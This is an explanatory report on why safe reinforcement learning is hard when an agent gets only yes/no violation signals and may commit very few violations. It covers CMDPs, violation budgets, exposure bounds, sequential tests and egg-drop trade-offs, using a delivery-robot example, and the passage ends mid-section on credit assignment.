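# Safe reinforcement learning with yes/no violation signals and very few permitted violations: why it is hard

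## The setting: a yes/no safety signal and a small allowance of violations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as covering safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". It matters whether the constraints apply during learning, because an agent that practises in a simulator can crash ten thousand times without harming anyone and still end up driving safely, while an agent that learns on a real road can cause harm with each crash.

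In some stricter settings, the agent's only safety information is whether a violation has occurred, and it may commit only a handful of violations before learning has to stop. Each condition is difficult alone, but together they undermine the way reinforcement learning normally works, because the agent learns from mistakes but can make only a few and gets little information from each.

### The constrained Markov decision process

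At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation (for a robot, perhaps its position and joint angles), and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities the agent does not know at the start, and returns a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one attempt from a starting state to an end, such as a single trip. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

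The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), to which Eitan Altman devoted a book in 1999. It attaches a second number to every step, the cost c, and sets a ceiling d, the cost limit. For an episode of T steps the agent's task is to

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where r is the reward and E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce.

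OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, explains the appeal of this model with a self-driving car. If the designer sets the fine for each collision in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration.

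The CMDP does not specify the form of the cost. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, some costs are graded, such as one that grows as the agent rises above a permitted height. Others are binary, such as the cost for exceeding a speed limit or for touching the ground with a restricted limb. A binary cost of this kind is a violation indicator, equal to 1 when the agent breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The sum of the costs is then the number of violations, and d is the highest expected number allowed per episode. The indicator does not measure how far the agent is from the limit. An agent slightly over the speed limit gets the same 1 as an agent at twice the limit, and an agent just under it gets the same 0 as one that is parked.

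Designers would usually want to measure the degree of danger, but often nobody can. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) motivates its work with the example of a four-legged robot learning to run, which may fall, suffer damage and be unable to attempt further trials. Even a modest failure can be hard to interpret. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The missed grasp does not reveal whether the robot had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chose an unsuitable grip or moved too late.

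One of Ray and colleagues' examples is a question-answering system that must not mislead people about medical emergencies. A doctor reviewing an answer can say that it is dangerous, but would find it much harder to rate the danger on a numerical scale and keep that scale consistent over thousands of answers. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) point out in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that safety feedback is often only binary, particularly when it comes from human experts. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses binary labels because evaluators find them easier to assign.

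### A robot with twenty routes

From here on, this report uses the example of a delivery robot with 20 unfamiliar routes to choose from. The robot never falls on 15 of them, but on each of the other five it has a 2% chance of falling per trip. It does not know which five. Its owner will tolerate three falls in total.

In CMDP terms, each trip is an episode, the route is the action, and faster deliveries earn more reward. The indicator c is 1 if the robot falls, which ends the trip, and 0 if it arrives. The robot can also stand still at the depot, with no reward and no risk of falling.

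Each trip along one of the five dangerous routes is an exposure, whether or not the robot falls. Exposures far outnumber violations, because on average 49 out of 50 exposures end with the label 0, the same label that a safe route produces.

### Two senses of "sparse"

Researchers often call such safety signals sparse, and the word refers to two separate difficulties. One is that violations are rare. The robot can travel a dangerous route for weeks without falling, so most of its data contain no falls to learn from.

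Labels also arrive late. The Safety Gym test suite reports a cost at every time step, which shows when the agent touched an obstacle. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume only an indicator that switches to 1 once the agent has failed catastrophically and the episode is over. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, an evaluator reviews recorded episodes after they end, and only some of them, because reviewing them all would take too much effort.

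Rarity and lateness can occur separately. If a robot arm crosses a line once a month and a sensor sounds immediately, the signal is rare but prompt. If an inspector reviews the day's driving logs each evening and rejects half of them, the signal is late but frequent. Rarity increases the number of episodes the agent needs. Lateness makes it unclear which of the many actions in an episode was at fault, and more rejected logs help only if the episodes differ in informative ways.

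### Four demands that sound alike

"The agent must hardly ever violate the constraint" can mean at least four things. The table shows what each would permit over 10,000 learning episodes if the agent stayed at the limit throughout.

| Demand | What it restricts | What it permits in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Violation budget, B = 3 | the total number of violations over the learning run | 3 violations |
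| Cost limit, d = 0.01 | the expected number of violations per episode | about 100 violations |
| Failure probability of at most 0.01 | the chance that an episode contains any violation at all | about 100 episodes with violations, and any number of violations in each |
| No violation, with probability one | every episode that could possibly occur | none |

A cost limit of d = 0.01 may be strict for a finished policy, but over a learning run of 10,000 trips it allows 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 violations. If the robot picks a route at random every time, it takes a dangerous one on a quarter of its trips and falls with probability 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 per trip. It therefore satisfies the limit without learning anything, and falls about 50 times in 10,000 trips.

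A limit on the average number of violations per episode does not enforce a budget on the total, however small the limit is. A budget of three violations in 10,000 episodes works out to an average of 0.0003 per episode, but an agent with exactly that average will often exceed three. If violations occur independently at that rate, their total roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 3 and exceeds 3 in about 35% of learning runs. To reduce that chance to 5%, the designer would have to lower the mean to about 1.4 violations per run, or about 0.00014 per episode, which is some seventy times stricter than d = 0.01.

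An average can also hide how harm is distributed across episodes. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their constraint on expected cost does not guarantee that each episode stays under the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example on a simulated four-legged robot, with a limit on the cost of each episode. One learning method exceeded the limit in 18% of episodes and another in 36%, but both had an average excess cost of about 2.2, because the first exceeded it by about 12 each time and the second by about 6.

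The difference between a cost limit and a bound on failure probability comes from episodes that contain several violations. Imagine one policy that commits ten violations in 1 episode out of 100, and another that commits a single violation in 10 episodes out of 100. Both average 0.1 violations per episode, while their failure probabilities are 1% and 10%. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that links the two quantities:

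P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations].

So a designer who wants a failure probability of at most 0.01 can guarantee it by requiring an expected violation count of at most 0.01. But this rule is overly cautious, since it excludes the policy with the rare bursts, which met the target. For this reason, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two kinds of constraint as separate and extend an existing training method to handle both. The two constraints are the same when an episode ends at its first violation, as the robot's trips do, because the count can then only be 0 or 1.

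A constraint that must hold with probability one rules out an action with a 2% risk of violation just as it rules out one with a 90% risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that allows some damage: a binary signal indicates damage, and the total within one episode must, with probability one, never exceed a fixed allowance. The strictest case is an allowance of zero. The paper shows that with a larger allowance, a policy that looks only at the current state is not good enough. In its example, an agent can go left, which earns reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. The best policy goes left until the allowance is used up and then goes right. An agent with no memory of past damage cannot do this, and the only memoryless policy that satisfies the constraint always goes right and earns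 the least. The paper therefore adds the remaining allowance to the state, as a counter that drops by one with each unit of damage.

A violation budget B applies the same kind of count to the whole learning run instead of a single episode. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven common constraint formulations, each a condition that a policy either meets or fails. A budget is instead a condition on the learner, which may try hundreds of policies, and the violations of all of them count toward B.

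The budget by itself is easy to keep. The robot can count its falls and stand still for good after the third, which guarantees that it respects B = 3 as long as standing still is safe. Finding good routes by the third fall is hard.

### Safety during learning and safety of the result

Most algorithms for CMDPs aim to produce a safe policy by the end of training. Wachi and colleagues sort methods by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after the policy has stopped changing (convergence). Many of the best-known methods, including those in most software libraries, guarantee safety at neither stage. Castellano and colleagues note that methods based on expected cost typically reach a permissible policy only in the limit, with a possibly unbounded number of violations along the way. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) rejects satisfying constraints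 "on average" in safety-critical uses because the agent takes a large number of unsafe actions while learning.

Ray and colleagues measured the safety of the final policy separately from safety during training. They compared PPO, a widely used algorithm with no safety constraint, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for violations. Judged by its final policies, PPO-Lagrangian had almost solved the problem, since over 18 simulated tasks they exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as PPO's did. But its average cost over all of training was still 24.5% of PPO's.

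Even their measure for the training period, the total cost divided by the number of steps, is more lenient than a budget, which counts every violation in full however long the run is. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can "average away" bad behaviour early on.

Theorists often use "constraint violation" to mean the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds d. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, has a strict setting in which the learned policy must have zero constraint violation. A car that crashes in one episode out of a hundred meets that standard if d = 0.01. Safety "with high probability" can also refer to averages. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs during learning has an expected cost of at most d. Individual episodes may still exceed that limit.

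An agent can make its mistakes in simulation instead, and this works better than it once did. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training. But an agent can learn to avoid a hazard in simulation only if the simulator contains it, and nobody can simulate the robot's five bad routes without already knowing what makes them bad. Ray and colleagues expected the same problem wherever a system deals with people or very complex surroundings, and thought it would push training into the real world.

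### Why ordinary learning needs repeated mistakes

An agent cannot learn the value of an action it never tries, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first, the arm may flail at random because it does not yet know what to do, and hit someone working nearby. Vignola and colleagues argue that every interaction is exploratory while the agent is uncertain about how its surroundings respond, including interactions that look routine.

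An agent seldom learns to avoid an unsafe action from one bad experience. Suppose an agent at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, and turning left sometimes ends in a crash. After a batch of episodes, a typical algorithm compares the average result of each turn and slightly raises the probability of the better one. The change is small because averages over a few episodes are noisy, and a large step might follow the noise. The probability of turning left therefore falls gradually, as the agent keeps turning left and crashing over many batches.

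Adding a constraint does not remove this dependence. In the Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested, the penalty rises when the measured cost is above the limit. As long as no crash occurs, the measured cost is zero and the penalty gradually falls.

This pattern appears in the experiments of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). Under soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, violations accumulated during training, and their total levelled off only as the policy converged. With a filter that had a strict safety guarantee between the agent and its environment, no violations occurred in either task in any of the five repetitions. But such a filter requires prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous, which the robot with twenty routes lacks. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that an agent that starts without this knowledge and learns online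 from only a binary failure signal must fail a few times.

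## How many violations it takes to find out what is unsafe

We can calculate how many failures an agent needs to find out what is unsafe if the problem is simple enough, as in a multi-armed bandit. The agent picks from the same options at every trial, regardless of its earlier choices, and sees the result. The delivery robot's choice among 20 routes is a bandit problem. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) at first leave rewards aside and study only how an agent discovers which options are unsafe. Each trial returns a damage signal, which is their name for the violation indicator. Each option has its own damage probability μ, which the agent does not know.

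### One violation for each unsafe option

Under the strictest standard, an option is unsafe if it can cause damage at all. The paper's rule for this case permanently drops an option the first time it causes damage. The rule never removes a safe option, because safe options never cause damage. As long as the agent keeps trying every remaining option, it eventually removes all the unsafe ones.

To find the expected exposure, consider a single unsafe option. The agent drops it after the first try with probability μ, after the second with probability (1 − μ)μ, and so on, so the average number of tries is

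μ + 2(1 − μ)μ + 3(1 − μ)²μ + … = 1/μ.

With M unsafe options, the expected exposure is therefore at most

1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μ_M,

however long the agent continues and in whatever order it tries the options. Castellano and colleagues contrast this with regret, the usual measure of performance in bandit problems, which is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Regret unavoidably keeps growing as the trials go on, whereas exposure stops growing once the agent has dropped the last unsafe option.

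The robot has five dangerous routes, each with a 2% risk of a fall per trip. Each route leaves the list at its first fall, so the robot falls exactly five times and makes 5 × 50 = 250 dangerous trips on average. If the risk were 0.1% instead, the robot would still fall five times, but it would make about 5,000 dangerous trips.

The falls come further and further apart. If the robot chooses at random among the routes still on its list, the first fall takes 200 trips on average, since a quarter of the trips are dangerous and one in 50 of those ends in a fall. When only one dangerous route is left among 16, the robot takes it on one trip in 16, and the last fall takes another 800 trips. The whole search averages about 1,960 trips. (The paper's simplified formula gives about 1,590, which is too low. It replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M with log(M + 1), and the sum is always larger than that.)

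A budget of three falls is therefore too small to find all five dangerous routes. Three falls remove three routes and leave 17 on the list, two of them dangerous. Choosing a better order of trips does not help, because the robot learns nothing about the other routes from a fall on one. If the robot knew that all five routes were dangerous because of one shared feature, such as a steep cobbled hill, a single fall on the hill could be enough to remove them all.

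The robot may not need to find all five, though. Suppose it knows from a map how fast each route is. It can then start with the fastest and move on to the next only after a fall, so it falls once for each dangerous route that is faster than the fastest safe one. If speed and danger are unrelated, it falls 5/16 (about 0.3) times on average, and more than three times in only about 1 in 1,000 cases. But if the five dangerous routes are also the five fastest, perhaps because they are shortcuts over rough ground, it falls five times before it settles on a safe route. Whether three permitted falls are enough depends on whether the most rewarding options are also the dangerous ones, which the robot cannot know in advance.

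### When a small risk is acceptable

Now suppose the owner accepts any route with a fall risk of up to 1%. A single fall no longer shows that a route is unacceptable, since the robot can fall on acceptable routes too. The robot has to judge from how often it falls on a route whether the risk is above 1%.

Castellano and colleagues do this with a sequential probability ratio test, a method from the statistician Abraham Wald. The agent keeps a running score for each option and checks it after every trial, instead of waiting for a fixed number of trials. The score compares the hypothesis that the option's risk is at the limit μ with the hypothesis that it is μ − ε, where ε is called the slack. After damage, the agent adds log(μ/(μ − ε)) to the score, which is positive. After a clean trial, it adds log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)), which is negative and usually small. It drops the option when the score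 reaches log(1/α), where α is an error rate. An option with a risk of μ − ε or less has at most a probability α of ever being dropped.

With a limit of 1%, a slack of 0.5 percentage points and an error rate of 5%, each fall adds 0.69 to the score (using natural logarithms), each clean trip subtracts 0.005, and the threshold is 3.0. About 138 clean trips cancel out one fall, and the robot has to fall at least five times on a route before it can drop that route. On a route with a true risk of 2%, the test takes between 336 and 413 trips on average, with seven or eight falls. Removing all five dangerous routes takes between 34 and 41 falls under this more lenient standard, compared with five under zero tolerance.

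Routes just over the limit are the most expensive. For these, the expected number of trials is roughly log(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it is

kl(μ, μ − ε) = μ log(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)).

With the settings above, removing a route just over the 1% limit takes at least 1,540 trips and 15 falls. If the owner cuts the slack to 0.1 percentage points to make a finer distinction, removing the same route takes about 55,000 trips and 550 falls.

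A wide slack reduces the number of falls, but the test gives no guarantee for options whose risk lies between μ − ε and μ. A high α also reduces falls but drops more good options. When Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 options with damage probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 20% and a limit of 10%, raising α lowered the exposure and left fewer safe options at the end. They also show that zero tolerance is an extreme case of the test. As ε approaches μ, the lower hypothesis becomes "no risk at all", and a single damage event pushes the score past any threshold.

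The test can only drop options and never declares one safe. A good route simply stays under test, probably forever.

### What clean trials prove

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial ends with no cases of a feared side effect. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, they cannot conclude that the drug does not cause the side effect. They can only put an upper limit on the risk.

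If the true risk per trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so a higher risk would have produced at least one violation with a probability of more than 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, which for 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

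This approximation is called the rule of three. After 100 trips without a violation on one route, the robot can rule out a risk above about 3%, but this is weak evidence of safety because the dangerous routes have a risk of only 2%. Even a perfectly safe route gets the same 3% limit after 100 trips. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug safety, where the rule can overestimate the frequency of a side effect that has not been observed.

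The robot needs 149 clean trips on a route to rule out a 2% risk, and 2,995 to certify that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. No number of clean trips can prove that the risk is zero.

Certification can also use up the violation budget. A route with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 is ten times safer than the 1-in-1,000 standard requires, but the robot still has a 26% chance of falling at least once in 2,995 trips. After one fall it can continue the test, but it then needs about 4,740 trips in total with no second fall. A route must be far safer than the standard to have a high probability of passing at the first attempt.

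All this assumes the agent notices every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study's researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero harms. If the robot's sensor misses half of its falls, n trips without a recorded fall support an upper limit of only about 6/n on the chance of a fall per trip.

### Exchanging violations for trials

The calculations so far treat each option separately. When the options have a natural order, one trial can show whether many of them are safe, and an agent can then save trials by accepting more violations. A well-known puzzle shows how many trials this saves. Someone has a few identical eggs and wants to find the lowest floor of a building from which a dropped egg breaks. Each drop is a trial and each broken egg is a violation.

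With one egg, the only reliable method is to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs and 100 floors, the first drop can be from floor 14. If the egg breaks, the second egg can be dropped from floors 1 to 13 in turn. If the first egg survives, the next drop is 13 floors higher, at floor 27, then 12 floors higher, at floor 39, and so on. Each step is one floor shorter than the last to make up for the drop already used, so the total never exceeds 14 drops.

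Boardman (2004), in *The Egg-Drop Numbers*, finds the general formula and gives a short counting proof. Write 0 for a drop that the egg survives and 1 for a drop that breaks it. A search with T drops and at most B breakages then produces a string of T digits with at most B ones. Two cases that produce the same string are indistinguishable, so the search can distinguish at most

C(T,0) + C(T,1) + … + C(T,B)

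cases, where C(T,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the T drops. A building with 100 floors has 101 cases, because the egg may survive even a fall from the top. The table gives the smallest T for which the sum reaches 101.

| Breakages permitted | Drops needed for 100 floors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 7 |

The second permitted breakage saves 86 drops, and the third saves five more. With seven permitted breakages, the searcher can halve the range at each drop, and extra eggs don't reduce the number of drops any further.

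With no permitted breakages, the sum is 1 for every T, so the searcher cannot tell any two cases apart. The searcher learns nothing from a drop that is certain to leave the egg whole. In this model, an agent can learn about danger only from trials that could end in a violation.

The small numbers in the table depend on two assumptions. The danger is deterministic, so one drop shows whether a floor is safe, and it is ordered, so an egg that breaks at one floor would break at every higher floor. The robot's speed might have such an order, if going faster is never safer. If every trip above some unknown speed ended in a fall, the robot could find that speed among 100 settings in nine trips with at most three falls. But if a trip above that speed ended in a fall only 2% of the time, the robot would need 149 trips without a fall to clear a setting with 95% confidence, and the nine trips could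 become more than 1,300. The robot would still fall at most three times if it treated every fall as proof that the setting is too fast. The 20 routes have no such order, so the robot has to test them one by one.

Finding more than one limit also uses up the permitted violations faster. *Egg Drop Problems* (Cao, Chen and Miller, 2026) extends the puzzle to a rectangle in which an egg breaks if either of its two coordinates is too large. Finding both limits takes at least two eggs. With only two, the search has to go step by step along each axis in turn, and the paper's method needs up to 100 drops for a 50-by-50 rectangle. With a third egg, it needs up to 20. If the robot had separate limits on speed and load, it would need at least two falls in the worst case to find both.

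The puzzle also describes a kind of learning in which no objects break. *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers a learner that labels examples as positive or negative and may answer "I don't know". The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It checks how the remaining candidates would label each example. If only a small minority disagrees, it goes with the majority, and if the split is more even, it abstains. Either way, it is then told the right label and crosses off the candidates that were wrong.

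With N candidates, a learner that may never make a mistake can need as many as N − 1 abstentions. If it may make k mistakes, (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are enough. For 10,000 candidates, the learner needs up to 9,999 abstentions with no mistakes allowed and at most 40 with three allowed. As in the egg puzzle, the first few permitted mistakes reduce the number of abstentions the most.

But this learner sees the correct label even when it abstains, whereas a robot that stays at the depot does not find out whether it would have fallen. The two cases are more alike when someone can inspect an action before it takes effect. For example, if a doctor checks a medical system's answers before any patient reads them, the system can learn from a dangerous answer without harming anyone. It can then learn from reviews instead of violations, and the main resource it uses is the doctor's time.

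### Is safety easier to learn than good performance?

Castellano and colleagues argue that finding safe actions is fundamentally different from finding the best action, and easier, because safety is a logical property. An action is either safe or unsafe, whereas finding the best one requires comparing averages.

The argument is sound under zero tolerance, because one fall proves that a route is unsafe, and the robot needs 1/μ trips on average to see one. By contrast, to find out which of two routes is faster, the robot has to average over many trips, because traffic varies from day to day. The number of trips it needs grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two average travel times, so halving the difference quadruples the number of trips.

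The advantage disappears once the constraint tolerates some risk. For a small slack ε, the divergence in the sequential test is approximately ε²/(2μ(1 − μ)), so the number of trials also grows with 1/ε². The robot is now estimating an average, just as it does with delivery times. The same problem arises with a cost limit d above zero or with a limit on the failure probability per episode. (With a cost limit, the difficulty also depends on the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest available policy.)

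One constraint that tolerates damage keeps the advantage. When the total damage in an episode must never exceed a fixed allowance, the agent can still reason in yes/no terms. In their paper on almost-sure constraints, Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget k*(s, a) as the smallest remaining allowance with which an agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within the allowance. It satisfies

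k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [δ(s, a, s′) + min over actions a′ of k*(s′, a′)],

where δ is 1 if damage can occur on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The agent assumes the worst possible next state and then the best available action. The probabilities do not appear in the formula, so the agent only has to learn which transitions and which kinds of damage can happen, and not how often they do.

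"Easier" here means the agent needs fewer trials. For an agent with a violation budget, a trial that reveals danger is worse than one that reveals a slow route. The robot can take slow routes a thousand times to compare their speeds, and the owner loses only time. But even under zero tolerance, each dangerous route it identifies uses up one of its three permitted falls.

### Problems with several steps

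In most tasks an agent takes many steps per episode, and a step that does no harm itself can lead to a state where harm is unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues extend their zero-tolerance rule to this case by counting an action in a given state as unsafe if every way of continuing after it carries some risk of damage.

The barrier learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Every entry starts at 0, which stands for "presumed safe". After each step, the learner changes the entry for the state and action it just used to −∞ if the step caused damage or led to a state in which every action already has the entry −∞. It never again selects an action whose entry in the current state is −∞.

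Suppose a ramp leads to an icy platform on which every possible move can end in a fall. The learner first marks the moves on the platform as unsafe, and it takes one fall to mark each move. The next time it takes the ramp and arrives at the platform, it marks the ramp as well, without another fall. The marks in the table thus spread backwards from the place where damage occurs to the action that led there. This works only if the damage signal arrives at the step that caused the damage.

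The paper proves that the expected number of steps until the table is correct is at most

(L + 1) × (N/ρ) × log(N + 1),

where N is the number of state-action combinations and ρ is the smallest probability of any transition that can occur. L is the lag, the largest number of steps that may pass before an unsafe action can show its damage. Since the exposure cannot exceed the number of steps, it has the same bound.

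Castellano and colleagues compare this with a known bound for learning a nearly optimal policy, and conclude that learning safety is much more efficient. Ignoring logarithms, the safety bound has the factor (L + 1)/ρ where the other has 1/((1 − γ)³η²). Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and η is the accepted shortfall from the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the second factor is 100,000. A hazard that occurs once in a million steps makes the first factor at least a million, which reverses the comparison. The barrier learner therefore works best when damage is fairly likely to follow an unsafe action. An agent that faces rare accidents may need longer to learn which actions are safe than to learn a nearly optimal policy.

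The proof also assumes that the learner can sample any state-action pair, as if someone could put the robot down anywhere, let it make one move and pick it up again. A real robot that reaches the icy platform has to get off it, and may fall again on moves it has already marked as unsafe. A learner that cannot reset itself may therefore fall more times before it finds out that the ramp is dangerous.

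In the paper's simulation, a robot learned to move around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The room had 21 × 21 positions, with eight headings and eight actions, which gives 28,224 combinations. The robot built its table over two million episodes, each ending with a collision or after 100 steps. It then learned to reach a goal, and in tests at several stages of this second phase it succeeded in all 100 attempts. A standard agent without the table succeeded in 49 of 100 attempts after 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000. But this comparison leaves out the first robot's collisions while building the table. Because the table treats each combination separately, the robot cannot apply what it learns at one position to the next. If only 1% of the combinations could cause a collision directly, and the robot had to discover each of them by colliding, it would need about 280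 collisions.

### Bounds on violations at every step

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) bounds the total violation during learning. In its model, each state has an unknown cost c between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if c is above a threshold τ. The agent sees only a noisy measurement of c. Each step in an unsafe state adds the excess c − τ to the total, and safe steps do not reduce it. The model does not assume that every state has a safe action.

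Their algorithm optimistically treats a state as safe until the measurements show otherwise, and a transition as impossible until it has happened. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states it has classified as unsafe to find those from which the agent might be unable to avoid reaching an unsafe one. It then plans for the highest reward using only the actions that still look safe. As data accumulate, it rules out more of the dangerous actions.

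Over T steps with S states, the total violation grows at most roughly as √(ST), plus a term that does not depend on T. With 20 states and a million steps, √(ST) is about 4,500. The total may keep rising, but the average violation per step goes to zero. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case if it always keeps its expected loss of reward below 1/24 of the maximum. Any such algorithm has an expected violation at least of order √(ST) on some problem.

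Problems are hardest when some states are only slightly over the threshold. If a state exceeds the threshold by g, the agent needs on the order of 1/g² noisy measurements to detect this. Each visit adds g to the total violation, so the state contributes on the order of 1/g. When every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the total therefore stops growing with T. The sequential test also needs the most trials for options close to the limit.

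A bound that does not grow with T can still be far above a budget of three violations. Part of the bound comes from transitions that the agent has not yet seen. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are up to S²AH such transitions, and each can lead to as many as H unsafe steps. For 20 states, four actions and ten steps, this part of the bound is 400 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 160,000 unsafe steps.

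These totals also add up the sizes of violations rather than counting them. An agent may need to visit a state that exceeds the threshold by 0.01 about 10,000 times before it recognises the state as unsafe. Those visits add up to a violation of 100 in Xiong and colleagues' measure, but a violation indicator would return a 1 on each visit, so all 10,000 would count against a budget.

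## What a yes/no label leaves out: the edge of danger and the action at fault

To stay safe, an agent has to know how close it is to breaking the constraint and, after a violation, which actions to change. A yes/no label doesn't measure how close the agent is, and if the label arrives late, it also doesn't identify the action at fault.

### How close the danger is

Bennett and colleagues illustrate the missing distance using an example with one action and a state that is a single number. The learner knows that a boundary point separates safe states from unsafe ones, and it has seen a cluster of each, with a gap between them. With yes/no labels, the boundary could be anywhere in the gap, so every state there is uncertain. With numeric readings that are positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and that change linearly on average, the learner can fit a straight line and find where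 it crosses zero. Only a narrow band around that point stays uncertain. The numeric learner does better even though its readings are noisy and the yes/no labels are always correct.

The region of disagreement is the set of cases the learner is still unsure about. The learner starts with a set F of candidate safety rules, one of which is correct. Each rule f gives a label f(s, a), safe or unsafe, to every action a in every state s. The learner discards any rule that contradicts its data D and keeps the rest, V(D). The region of disagreement is then

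RD(D) = {(s, a) : f(s, a) ≠ f′(s, a) for some f and f′ in V(D)}.

Outside this region all the remaining rules agree, so the learner knows whether an action is safe without trying it. SABRE, Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, seeks out states inside the region and asks an expert to label them. The size of the region depends on F. If every rule in F has a single boundary point, a few labels can be enough to classify most of the line. If F contains every possible rule, as it does for the delivery robot's 20 unrelated routes, the robot learns from each label about at most the route it tried.

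Suppose the robot always tips over in bends above a certain speed, somewhere between 10 and 20 km/h. It makes three trips without tipping over. The table compares the labels from these trips with readings from a sensor that measures how many more degrees the robot could have leaned before tipping.

| Speed (km/h) | Violation indicator | Remaining margin (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 14.3 |
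| 12 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 14 | 0 | 6.1 |

From the labels, the robot learns only that the limit is at least 14 km/h, so the region of disagreement runs from 14 to 20. The sensor readings fall by about two degrees for each extra km/h. If the robot knows that the margin shrinks linearly with speed, it can fit a line, which reaches zero at 16.9 km/h. If the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, the 95% confidence interval for the limit runs from about 16.4 to 17.5.

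With only yes/no labels, the robot must fall at least once to lower the upper end of its range. If the true limit is 17.1 km/h and the robot raises its speed by 1 km/h per trip, it arrives safely at 15, 16 and 17 km/h and falls at 18. Unlike the searcher in the egg puzzle, a robot with a margin sensor also learns from trips that are certain to be safe, because the margin shrinks before the robot falls.

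This advantage holds only if the readings keep following a straight line. If the wheels grip well up to 15 km/h and then suddenly slide, the readings at 10, 12 and 14 don't show that the slide is coming. The robot may then drive at 16 with confidence and fall, whereas labels alone would have left it uncertain about 16.

Numeric readings also add little when the learner already has many safe and unsafe examples. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, selected safe-looking episodes from recordings of 15 simulated tasks and trained policies to imitate them. An episode was unsafe if its total cost exceeded a limit of 20 or 25, depending on the task. When they trained the selector on 200 yes/no labels, the policies met the limit on 11 tasks, and replacing the labels with the actual costs brought no improvement. But the recordings contained a lot of unsafe behaviour, since policies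 that imitated randomly selected episodes exceeded the limit on 14 tasks. A selector with examples from both sides of the boundary has little need to extrapolate, whereas an agent with a small violation budget sees almost all its examples from the safe side.

Even in these experiments, distance from the limit mattered for episodes close to it. When the limit is 25, an episode with a cost of 25 is labelled safe and one with a cost of 26 is labelled unsafe. A policy that imitates every episode labelled safe also copies those that barely passed. Haroon and Fleming trained another selector on pairs of short clips, marked only with which clip was safer, and it could rank episodes by safety. Both approaches met the limit on 11 tasks, and the policies based on the ranking had a lower average cost on nine of them.

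### Which action was at fault

Suppose the robot's owner inspects a delivered parcel and finds the contents broken. The robot made 16 turns on the way, and any of them may have been too rough. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this a credit assignment problem, which is worst in long tasks because many combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome.

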